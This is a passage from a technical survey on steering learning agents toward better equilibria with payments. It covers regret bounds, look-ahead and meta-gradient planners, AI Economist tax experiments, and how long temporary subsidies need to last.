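It stops being an equilibrium only if the planner offers one firm more than the 0.5 it would lose by switching alone. In that case the firm switches and collects the money. A planner with a budget of $B$ can afford this fewer than $2B$ times. Each of these rounds adds at most 1 to a firm's regret on the scale of $R(T)$, so the total stays below $2B$. The firms wait until round $B^2$ before settling on the equilibrium because that is when their regret allowance of $2\sqrt{T}$ reaches $2B$.

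With a budget of 100, the planner can keep the firms off the old standard for at most 10,200 rounds in total. Over a million rounds, the firms therefore use the old standard about 99% of the time.

Real firms are unlikely to behave like those in the proof, which read each offer before they move and return to the old standard as soon as the money stops, however well the new one has worked. The result shows that low regret alone cannot guarantee success on a fixed budget, but it does not show that a temporary subsidy fails with ordinary learners. To keep the firms in the proof off the old standard for even half of $T$ rounds, the planner needs $B^2+2B \ge T/2$, so its total spending must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

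### A small bonus and a large promise

For games in which everyone moves at once, and a target that assigns each agent one action, the payment rule is short:

| What happens in the round | Payment to agent $i$ |
|---|---|
| Everyone plays the target | $\alpha$ |
| Agent $i$ plays the target but someone else does not | $1+\alpha$ |
| Agent $i$ does not play the target | 0 |

The bonus $\alpha$ is small. The extra 1 compensates an agent for other agents' deviations, and comes from k-implementation.

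Under this rule, the target action beats every alternative by at least $\alpha$. If everyone else plays the target, agent $i$ already does at least as well by playing it too, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus adds $\alpha$ to that advantage. If someone else deviates, the target action might earn nothing in the game itself, but the payment raises its total to at least $1+\alpha$, while any alternative earns at most 1. Without the bonus, an alternative could tie with the target action, and a no-regret learner could then play that alternative forever.

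Let $\delta_i$ be the share of rounds in which agent $i$ is off target. Each of these rounds costs the agent at least $\alpha$ compared with playing the target throughout, so its regret is at least $\alpha T\delta_i$. The largest payment is $1+\alpha$, which is at most 2, so regret is also at most $3R(T)$. Zhang and colleagues use a factor of 4, which leaves some margin. Adding up over $n$ agents gives

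$$\sum_i \delta_i \;\le\; \frac{4nR(T)}{\alpha T} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{where } \varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

The share of rounds in which at least one agent is off target is therefore at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$, and the directness gap is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. An agent collects the bonus at most once a round, and the extra payment of 1 only when another agent is off target, so its average payment is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$. Agents learn faster with a larger bonus, but it costs more once they have learned. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ keeps both the gap and the average payment to each agent within $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

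### How long it takes

With two agents and $R(T)=\sqrt{T}$, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt{T}$.

| Rounds | $\varepsilon$ | Bonus $\alpha$ | Bound on gap and average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 1 million | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 0.0008 | 0.028 | 0.057 |

The bound falls in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. After a million rounds, the agents may still be off target 9% of the time, and each may have received about 180,000 in payments, in a game where it can earn at most 1 per round. A million rounds takes about 2,700 years if agents decide once a day, but only 12 days if they are programs that decide once a second. The guarantee therefore has practical value for automated bidding or network routing, but very little for a subsidy that people respond to once a year.

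Steering can be worth its cost well before the bound is small. Suppose the two firms would otherwise stay on the old standard, each earning 0.5 per round. Under the rule, each earns at least $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the game and receives at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in payments. A planner who weighs its spending equally against the firms' gains is certain to benefit once $3\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.5, which takes about 83,000 rounds.

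The slow rate comes from allowing equilibria in which an agent would lose nothing by switching. In many targets, each agent would lose at least some $m > 0$ by being the only one to deviate. The planner can then drop the bonus and promise $1+m$ to anyone who plays the target when someone else does not, so the target action always pays at least $m$ more than any other. The same derivation bounds the directness gap by $2\varepsilon/m$ and the average payment by $(1+m)\varepsilon/m$.

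For the two firms, $m$ is 1. After a million rounds, the gap and the average payment are both at most 0.016 instead of 0.18, and the planner is certain to come out ahead after about 2,300 rounds instead of 83,000. Its total spending now grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, which is the slowest growth possible, by the budget argument. In the Stag Hunt from the earlier sections, with payoffs divided by 3 to fit the scale, $m$ is one third and the gap after a million rounds is at most 0.048.

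These offers stay the same from round to round. The planner chooses $\alpha$ before play begins, based on the number of rounds it expects. The rule is therefore a fixed scheme, even though it was designed to steer agents that are still learning. The planner pays less over time because the agents trigger the large promised payment often at first but rarely later.

Agents, however, collect the bonus in every round in which everyone plays the target. A planner who prepared for a million rounds keeps paying each agent 0.089 in each of those rounds for as long as the scheme runs. The average payment goes to zero only as the planned number of rounds grows, because the planner can choose a smaller bonus when agents have more time to learn from a small difference.

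### When the planner sees only the moves that agents make

In a negotiation or a hand of poker, agents move several times, and most of the situations they could face never arise. Zhang and colleagues consider a planner with full feedback, who sees each agent's whole strategy, including its plans for those that did not arise. The planner can adjust payments so that each agent has the same incentives as if everyone else were playing the target, and add a small bonus. No payment needs to exceed 3, and the gap and average payment still shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$.

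Most planners would see only the moves that the agents made. With this trajectory feedback, no single cap on payments is high enough to steer the agents in every game. The proof uses a Stag Hunt with $n$ hunters and $n+1$ equally likely situations. In one, all the hunters go out together. In each of the others, a different hunter goes out alone and gets 0.5 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag.

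When the hunters go out together, they choose in turn, starting with one picked at random. Each gets 1 if they all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and they all get nothing. A hunter cannot tell when choosing whether it is alone or in the group. Everyone choosing stag and everyone choosing hare are both equilibria, but the stag equilibrium gives each hunter twice as much on average.

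Suppose everyone chooses hare. A hunter who switches to stag loses 0.5 whenever it is out alone. The planner could pay it for choosing stag when alone, but would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because a lone hunter choosing stag looks the same whatever the others would have done.

The planner could instead pay when the group hunts, the switching hunter moves first and the next hunter chooses hare. That never happens once everyone chooses stag, so the promise would eventually cost nothing. But it happens only $1/n$ as often as a solo hunt, so the payment has to exceed $n/2$ to make up for the loss. With 40 hunters, that is more than 20 times the largest payoff in the game. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any payment cap $M$, the planner fails in a game with about $4M$ hunters, even if the agents have zero regret. Full feedback would solve the problem, because the planner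 could check what the other hunters would have done while one hunted alone.

Steering works again if the cap can rise with the planned number of rounds. The planner pays $\alpha$ to everyone if all the agents have followed the target. Otherwise, it pays $M$ to each agent that has. The target is no longer dominant, so the proof has to cover all the agents jointly. An agent that deviates at the same time as another forgoes $M$, so deviations rarely coincide when $M$ is large. An agent that deviates alone then faces nearly the same incentives as it would in the equilibrium, and it also gives up $\alpha$.

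With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the cap grows as $T^{1/8}$, while average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$ and the directness gap as $T^{-1/4}$. Halving the bound on the average payment therefore takes 256 times as many rounds. The constants are also large. For a small game with 16 possible endings and $R(T)=\sqrt{T}$, the theorem's conditions hold only once $T$ reaches about 4.3 billion rounds, when the bound on the average payment is still 2.

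### Why some targets need advice

So far, the target has been a definite action for each agent. In some games the best equilibrium requires agents to randomise, and payments alone cannot keep them at that equilibrium.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they choose different ones. A third player, who makes no choice, loses 10 whenever the first two match. The combined payoff is −8 if they match and −2 if they don't. The first two cannot reliably mismatch in equilibrium, because either would gain by switching. In the best equilibrium, each tosses a coin to choose, and the average combined payoff is −5.

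A player in that equilibrium is indifferent between its two actions, so it has no incentive to keep choosing each half the time. If the planner pays a little more for one action, the player prefers that action. Zhang and colleagues describe learners who always settle on an equilibrium without randomisation if the planner's offers leave one available. In every round, these learners either match at no cost to the planner or must be offered more than the planner can afford in the long run.

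The planner can solve this by doing the randomising itself. It privately recommends an action to each agent, and the target becomes "follow the recommendation". This is a single strategy, so the planner can use the same payments as before, with a bonus for following and compensation for those who follow when others do not. The method can reach any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, meaning any pattern of recommendations that each agent is willing to follow if the others do. The recommendations can also convey information that the planner has and the agents lack. The rates are the same as for targets without randomisation, but the constants are larger because the game now includes the recommendations.

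### What happened in simulations

Zhang and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a sequential Stag Hunt for two players who learn by multiplicative weights. Without payments, three of the four starting points they mark lead to the worse equilibrium, and only the fourth, which is close to the better equilibrium, leads there. Payments that vanish as the players learn steer the other three to the better equilibrium too.

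The main experiments use four standard test games: three-player Kuhn poker, a very small form of poker; Sheriff, in which a smuggler tries to bribe an inspector; a small version of Battleship; and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. All the learners use CFR+, a leading no-regret algorithm for games of this kind. The planner computes the best equilibrium beforehand, watches for ten rounds without paying, and then begins to steer.

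The theorem's payments were too extreme to use, so Zhang and colleagues instead hold the large payment constant and adjust the bonus according to how far the players currently are from the target. In most cases, a modest constant payment, up to about 8, brings the players to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger payments get them there faster but cost more.

These results are much better than the bounds, but CFR+ is an efficient algorithm that does not resist steering to collect more payments, as the learners in the impossibility proofs do. The experiments also used a dynamic intervention, a bonus that depends on the current gap, whereas the simplest theorem uses a constant bonus.

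### Choosing the target while steering

Finding the best equilibrium in advance can take far more computation than a single round of learning. In the online version of the method, the planner steers the agents while searching for the equilibrium that best serves its objective, such as the agents' total payoff.

The planner uses a no-regret algorithm to choose recommendations. After each round, it scores them by how well they serve its objective, minus a penalty for whatever the agents could have gained by disobeying. This scoring pushes the recommendations towards an equilibrium that serves the objective well. With full feedback, the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/6}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Cutting them to a tenth takes a million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times when the planner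 knows the target. The intervention is dynamic here because the planner changes both its advice and its offers as it learns.

Zhang and colleagues extended this to trajectory feedback in games with simultaneous moves, but left sequential games as an open problem. Yorulmaz and Başar solved it in November 2026. In their result, the directness gap and the shortfall shrink roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and the payments shrink roughly as $T^{-1/8}$. This requires a stronger assumption about the agents. The planner labels each round, and every agent must have low regret over the rounds with each label, taken separately.

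Their planner also starts without knowing the agents' payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already solved this problem for games with simultaneous moves in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that if a leader does not know a learner's payoffs and can influence the learner only through its own moves rather than payments, it has no method that works against every no-regret learner.

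In a simulated Stag Hunt, Yorulmaz and Başar found that the agents began to follow advice almost at once. The early advice was close to random, so the agents first moved towards hunting stag half the time. The advice then shifted towards stag over tens of thousands of rounds, and the agents followed it. Most of the delay came from the planner's search for a good target.

### Targets that are not equilibria

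All of these methods require the target to be an equilibrium, possibly with the help of advice. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium even with advice, so no sequence of payments that vanish on average can steer agents to it.

Before any payment, each round of cooperation adds 1 to a player's regret. To get both players to cooperate in nearly every round, the planner must therefore pay each of them at least 1 per round on average in the long run, the same amount as the fixed scheme in the previous section. This is true however the payments vary from round to round, so a planner who can only give rewards saves nothing in the long run by adapting them. The same is true in Chicken, where the minimum average payment is 0.5 per player per round.

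In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) examine whether information could replace some of the payments. Two players decide whether to invest without knowing if times are good or bad, and a planner who does know can send them a public signal. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. A player who stays out gets 0, and one who invests alone gets 1. If both invest, each gets 2 in good times and −3 in bad times. The planner wants both to invest every time, but each would then lose 0.5 on average.

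An honest signal makes steering more expensive for this planner, because the players would invest willingly in good times but need 3 each in bad times, or 1.5 per round on average. If the planner sends no signal, the required payment falls to 0.5, and no signal can reduce it further. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, combining signals with payments that vanish on average cannot steer the players to the target.

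A planner who wants such a target has to keep paying permanently, and can only try not to pay much more than the target requires. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* takes this approach for large populations. It compares the planner's spending with a baseline that holds the target in place by continually offsetting differences in the agents' own rewards. The planner starts without knowing those rewards, and its total spending above the baseline grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

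## Planners that predict how agents will learn

Zhang and colleagues' method is slow because it assumes little about how agents learn. In 2018, Baumann and colleagues made a stronger assumption, that the planner can predict how each agent will adjust its behaviour after the current round. Their planner sets payments based on how those payments will affect that adjustment.

### Why trial and error serves a planner badly

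In each round, the agents have already moved by the time the planner pays them, so a payment changes only what they learn, and therefore what they do in later rounds. This complicates the obvious way to build an adaptive planner, which is reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earned a high reward. The planner's actions would be its payments, and its reward would be the agents' total payoff from the game, which is the same in the current round whatever the planner pays.

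Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a planner in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. A bonus slightly above 1 for pulling the lever solves the problem. The trial-and-error planner found a solution in one run out of eight, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the planner's settings. A trial-and-error planner needs luck because it has to repeat a good bonus in the same episode in which the agents' response to an earlier bonus appears.

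### Looking one learning step ahead

Suppose that each agent $i$ has a single adjustable number $\theta_i$, and cooperates with probability $x_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. Let $U_i$ be its expected payoff from the game and $B_i$ the bonus or fine it can expect from the planner. The planner's payment rule has adjustable numbers of its own, written $\varphi$. After each round, the agent moves a small step in the direction that raises its own total:

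$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\frac{\partial (U_i + B_i)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The planner cares about the total payoff from the game, $W=\sum_i U_i$, after all the agents have taken this step. For small steps, that is approximately

$$W(\theta+\Delta\theta)\;\approx\; W(\theta)+\sum_i \Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial W}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The planner then asks how this quantity changes with $\varphi$. Neither $W$ nor $U_i$ depends directly on the payments, so only $B_i$ contributes:

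$$\nabla_{\varphi} W(\theta+\Delta\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_i \left(\nabla_{\varphi}\frac{\partial B_i}{\partial\theta_i}\right)\frac{\partial W}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The term in brackets is the effect of a change in the payment rule on the agent's next step. The other factor is the effect of that step on everyone's combined payoff. Finally, the planner subtracts a charge for spending, with weight $\lambda$, and takes a step of its own:

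$$\Delta\varphi = \eta_p\Big[\nabla_{\varphi} W(\theta+\Delta\theta)-\lambda\,\nabla_{\varphi}\lVert B\rVert\Big].$$

Here $\eta_p$ is the planner's step size, and $\lVert B\rVert$ is the norm of the vector of expected payments, so fines count as spending just as bonuses do.

If the planner in a Prisoner's Dilemma pays every cooperator a bonus $b$, each player's learning step towards cooperation is proportional to $b-1$. With a bonus of 0.5, the players therefore still drift towards defection, and a trial-and-error planner would see the total payoff fall. The look-ahead rule raises the bonus anyway because the total falls more slowly with the bonus than without it, so it guides the planner long before the payments are large enough to reverse the players' behaviour.

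### Three games with the planner on and off

Baumann and colleagues added this planner to their runs of the three games. In these runs, two learners start with a 25% probability of cooperating and play 4,000 episodes. In each round, the planner could give each player up to 3 or take up to 3 away. Both step sizes were 0.01, the weight on spending was 0.0002, and the planner could calculate the players' expected payoffs exactly. Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and let the learners play another 4,000 episodes. The percentages are averages over ten runs.

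| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation, planner on | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, 4,000 episodes after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Average payments per round, planner on | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Lowest price per round of a fixed scheme that can only reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |

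With the planner on, the combined payoff came within 0.04 of the maximum of 6 in all three games. After the planner was switched off, cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium, and collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The combined payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 2.60, a little above the 2 from mutual defection, so in some runs one player had probably not finished relearning to defect. The 53.8% in Chicken is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken, so it might well have fallen further if the learners had continued.

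In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began training by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, because an incentive costs less when it targets the rarer action. A bonus of 1.1 for cooperating and a fine of 1.1 for defecting have the same effect on what the players learn. When players cooperate 25% of the time, the bonus costs an average of 0.275 per player per round, and the fine counts as 0.825 of spending. When they cooperate 95% of the time, the bonus costs 1.045 and the fine 0.055. By the end of training, the planner had stopped paying for mutual cooperation, and its spending per round was approaching zero.

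This makes the last two rows of the table hard to compare, because the fixed schemes whose costs it lists cannot punish agents. A fixed fine would also cost nothing once everyone cooperated. The planner's low spending in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore due more to its ability to fine agents than to its ability to adapt. Baumann and colleagues did not run a fixed scheme for comparison, and their planner had enough information to calculate one. Their experiment therefore shows that a planner can learn suitable incentives, but not that those incentives have to change.

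### Transfers and estimates

Baumann and colleagues also tested two variants. In the first, the planner could only move money between the players, so its budget always balanced. In the second, it had to estimate the gradients from sampled play instead of calculating them. Each cell gives the rate of mutual cooperation and, in brackets, the average payments per round.

| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
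|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, exact gradients | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Balanced budget, exact gradients | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Unrestricted, estimated gradients | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

Baumann and colleagues suggest that transfers suit Chicken because the planner only has to prevent one player from exploiting the other. In the Stag Hunt, they argue, the planner has to make mutual defection worse and mutual cooperation better, which transfers cannot do. But transfers can still make cooperation dominant in the Stag Hunt. If a player who defects on a cooperator has to hand over 1.1, the defector gets 0.9 instead of the 3 from cooperating, and the cooperator gets 1.1 instead of the 1 from defecting. The same transfer also makes cooperation dominant in the other two games.

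So the problem in the Stag Hunt is in how the planner learned. The average of 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45 points, is consistent with seven successful runs and three failures. The failures may be due to the planner's signal weakening as players defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to cooperation always adds 2 to the combined payoff. In the Stag Hunt, the switch adds 4 times the other player's probability of cooperating, which is almost nothing once both players mostly defect.

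Results worsened much more when the planner used estimated gradients. Cooperation fell by more than a third in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by almost half in Chicken, while payments rose to between four and eleven times their earlier level. In Stag Hunt, cooperation still reached 96%, but the planner paid out 4.89 per round, out of a possible 6 for both players together. Outside a simulation, a planner would have to work from estimates, so these are the more realistic results.

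The method also worked with more players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten learners and exact gradients, cooperation again became very likely with the planner and disappeared without it. The method worked less well when agents had to learn more complicated behaviour. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) applied the rule to the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting coins. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that other agent's reward by 2. If both agents take every coin they can, their rewards average zero. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, the planner raised the total reward above zero, but the gains varied widely and no run reached full cooperation. In one run, an agent ended up much worse off than if both had taken every coin.

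### Measuring the effect of the agents' updates

Yang and colleagues kept the idea of looking ahead but changed how the planner evaluates the next step. The agents update their behaviour under the current payments and play again, and the planner measures how well they do in this new play. The planner then works backwards through the update to find which change in payments would have led to better results. This calculation gives a meta-gradient, which is a gradient taken through another learner's gradient step. The planner can use it without a formula for the total payoff, in games with many moves and neural-network agents.

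In Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible score is about 26. Three agents earn 10 each, for a total of 30, minus 2 in penalties for pulling the lever and slightly more than 2 in bonuses. The meta-gradient planner reached that score, as well as the best score of about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. In a two-agent version, it learned to stop giving bonuses to the agent that used the door. The trial-and-error planner usually failed, and the 2018 look-ahead rule became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it to this game.

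The method was also tested in Cleanup, a game where agents gather apples that stop growing if nobody clears the waste. One of two agents learned to clean in return for incentives while the other gathered, and the pair did far better than under the trial-and-error planner.

A planner that looks only one step ahead can choose a payment rule that looks good after one learning update but bad after a thousand. In a simulated economy, the planner set taxes to raise the product of equality and productivity. Early in one run, it taxed skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal and immediately raised this product. Agents then learned that working hard was no longer worthwhile. Productivity fell to its lowest point about 7,600 episodes later, and the planner had to change its taxes to bring about a recovery.

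### Training a planner through the whole course of learning

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training a planner on long stretches of learning. Participants start with random behaviour and learn for 50 steps under a planner whose rule stays fixed. The planner's score is summed over all 50 steps, so earlier results count as well as the final one. The planner then adjusts its rule slightly and faces a new set of participants, 10,000 times in all. If it cannot calculate gradients, it can try 256 slightly different rules at each adjustment and move towards the ones that did best.

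In 12 two-player games, the resulting planner matched the best of the alternatives, which included Tit-for-Tat and a learning-aware method called LOLA, and it clearly beat them all in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the planner is itself one of the two players and maximises its own payoff, so its win does not show that the pair cooperated more.

In a second test, which fits the planner's problem better, four participants with unequal endowments decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6, and the planner decides how to divide it. The planner aims to maximise the participants' average payoff and trains on ten learning steps. It did better than dividing the pool equally, at random, in proportion to contributions, or in proportion to the share of their endowment each participant gave. It also performed best with 236 groups of people, although Balaguer and colleagues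 discarded 39% of the responses because participants dropped out. They report the size of the advantage only in graphs.

Once trained, this planner divides the pool by the same rule in every round, so it is a fixed scheme. It predicts how participants will learn only during training, in a simulator that can restart them thousands of times. A planner with a single real population can't restart it, but could use a scheme trained in simulation.

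### Taxes in a simulated economy

Ordinary reinforcement learning can still work for a planner in some settings. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used it to set income taxes while simulated workers learned how to respond. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. The planner can change the tax rates every year, and it shares the revenue equally among the workers.

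Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable, because each keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually. They also exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise, so the workers had already learned to respond sensibly to almost any rate.

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes. In the richer economy it did better:

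| Measure of welfare | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 workers | Gain over the Saez tax, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality times productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% gain on the second measure. Compared with no taxes at all, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%. The Saez formula did worse partly because it treats each worker's response as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder reduced the builder's purchases, which lowered the incomes of the workers who sold materials.

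These gains depend on the setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that tax policies rank differently under different measures of welfare, and that the simulated workers can respond only in the ways the model allows. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt the method on a smaller map, it failed to beat a schedule based on US federal taxes, but their own planner beat that schedule in most runs.

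Yang and colleagues also explain why trial and error works better here than in Escape Room. Workers earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always gets some feedback when it changes the rate. In Escape Room, nobody pulls the lever for a bonus of 0.9, so the planner learns nothing from offering it. Many social dilemmas have a similar threshold, below which an incentive doesn't change behavior.

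The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This lowered their total bill because the learned schedule taxed middle incomes more heavily than those just above and below. Under a progressive tax, a steady income would have kept the bill lowest. Even with this avoidance, the planner outperformed the Saez tax.

### Changing the payoffs without predicting the learners

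A planner that needs access to its agents' internal workings has limited use, since agents may have reasons to hide them. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes that requirement. Its planner uses a record of past play to estimate which action would be best for the group, which would be best for the agent under the current incentives, and which would be best for the agent without incentives. Where the agent's best action differs from the group's, the planner adjusts the incentives until the two match. The agent can learn by any method that eventually finds the action with the highest reward.

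In repeated versions of the three matrix games, IQ-Flow made both greed and fear negative. In Escape Room with five agents, it reached the best total of 28 faster than the meta-gradient planner. That total is 28 instead of 26 because it excludes the planner's payments. With ten agents, IQ-Flow reached the best total of 45, while the meta-gradient planner did no better than having no incentives. Yang and colleagues had reported that the meta-gradient planner succeeded in that case, but Guresti and colleagues could not reproduce the result. In Cleanup, the meta-gradient planner came close to the level that two agents reach when they share all their rewards, and IQ-Flow matched it. But IQ-Flow's results became erratic late in training, so Guresti and colleagues restarted the agents every 1,000 episodes.

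IQ-Flow's payment rule was then frozen and given to new agents, which learned much faster than agents with shared rewards and ended with a higher total reward. The best result therefore came from a fixed scheme again. IQ-Flow is closer to mechanism design than to steering, because it searches for payoffs that make cooperation the selfish choice and does not adjust them to how far the agents have learned.

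A planner can also avoid predicting how agents learn by changing its incentives much more slowly than they adapt. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the planner does this, moving incentives in whatever direction would raise welfare at the behaviour it currently sees. Like the look-ahead rule, it uses the effect of behaviour on welfare, but it ignores the effect of payments on learning. It does not need to know how the agents learn, as long as their learning settles at the equilibrium for the current incentives. To guarantee convergence, though, it must know in advance a safe range of incentives that contains the right one.

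### Agents that pay each other

Some groups of learners may cooperate without a planner. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) confirms that pairs of selfish gradient learners typically end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but finds that a large population can learn to cooperate if its members learn at different speeds.

In other methods, the agents pay each other. In LIO, each agent learns which payments will lead others to act in its favour, using meta-gradients as Yang and colleagues' central planner does. In MATE, cooperating agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For MATE to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token must be worth at least the larger of fear and one third of greed. That minimum is 1 with the payoffs used here. If every payoff triples, the dilemma is the same but a token worth 1 is too small.

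*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that adjusts to changes in rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the announced one. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the exploited neighbour's reward rises by the same amount.

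Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects and gets 4, while the other cooperates and has been averaging 0. Under DRIVE, the reply is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. This swaps the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, which makes cooperation dominant. The same swap would also make cooperation dominant in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues' balanced-budget planner had to learn this kind of transfer, whereas DRIVE calculates its size directly from the rewards, so tripling all payoffs triples the transfer.

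Altmann and colleagues compared the methods over 20 runs each in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a harvesting game with 12. With stable rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE, which was slightly more cooperative in the harvesting game. When rewards grew, shrank or oscillated during training, MATE's cooperation broke down in almost every case, sometimes falling below that of agents with no incentives. LIO maintained cooperation only in the four-agent Coin Game. DRIVE's cooperation was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero and the dilemma almost vanished.

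DRIVE's weakness is that it depends on agents reporting their own rewards. A defector that doesn't announce its reward receives no replies and keeps its reward of 4. Altmann and colleagues argue that it also gives up the chance to benefit from later exchanges, but in their analysis of the two-player game, an agent that stays silent has as much to gain from defecting as it would without DRIVE. A self-interested agent that can choose whether to take part would do best to defect and stay silent. DRIVE therefore suits systems whose designer can build the exchange into every agent.

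## Temporary interventions: when to start, when to stop and what lasts

When Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner, cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt but collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same happens in a large population under replicator dynamics, where a short calculation shows when a planner can stop providing incentives.

Suppose a share $x$ of the population cooperates and the planner pays every cooperator a subsidy $s$. Cooperation grows when the subsidy exceeds the advantage of defecting:

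$$s > x\,g+(1-x)\,f .$$

### How far a push has to go

In the Stag Hunt the advantage of defecting before any subsidy is $1-2x$, where $x$ is the share of cooperators, so with a subsidy $s$ cooperation grows when $x$ exceeds $(1-s)/2$. A subsidy of 0.5 therefore lowers the tipping point from one half to one quarter. With a subsidy above 1, cooperation grows from any starting share above zero, though under replicator dynamics a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread. If 1% cooperate at the start, a subsidy of 1.1 takes about 18 units of time to bring the share to one half, and a subsidy of 1.5 takes about 6.

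Waiting increases the subsidy the planner needs. When 40% of agents cooperate, any subsidy above 0.2 is enough. If the planner does nothing for 2.6 units of time, the share of cooperators falls to 20%, and the subsidy then has to exceed 0.6.

The planner can stop once more than half the population cooperates, but stopping right then is risky. Near this tipping point the two strategies earn almost the same, so cooperation grows very slowly without intervention. If the planner stops at 51%, the share of cooperators takes another 8.4 time units to reach 90%, and a loss of two percentage points early in that period would send it back towards zero. Continuing to 60% before stopping shortens the remaining wait to 3.8 time units and lets cooperation recover from a much larger loss.

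In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection has a payoff 1 higher than cooperation at every $x$, so the planner can never stop the subsidy without cooperation falling. When the earlier subsidy of 1.1 ends, cooperation falls from 99% back to 25% in less than 6 units of time, after taking 57 to rise. The fall is faster because defection has an advantage of 1 without the subsidy, while cooperation had an advantage of only 0.1 with it.

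In Chicken, the population reaches two thirds cooperators without a subsidy. A subsidy $s$ of up to 0.5 raises that share to $\tfrac{2}{3}(1+s)$, so 0.2 gives 80% and 0.5 gives full cooperation. When the subsidy ends, the population drifts back to two thirds, so the extra cooperation lasts only about as long as the payments.

So a temporary push lasts if the game without the subsidy has two stable states and the push carries the population past the unstable point between them. With two strategies, this requires fear to be positive and greed to be negative, and the tipping point is

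$$x^{*}=\frac{f}{f-g}.$$

The calculation assumes that the game is the same after the push as before it, which may not be true of a new product. *Subsidizing a New Technology* (Sadana and Zaccour, 2024) models a government that subsidises electric cars until total sales reach a target. Each sale lowers the cost of making the next car and also attracts new buyers. Total sales can't fall when the subsidy ends, so its effect on costs remains even if the market has no tipping point. But the manufacturer knows about the subsidy when it sets its price, and may raise the price to keep part of the money. The paper cites a finding that car makers in Spain raised prices by an average of €600 after the announcement of a scheme that paid people to replace old cars.

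### Hysteresis

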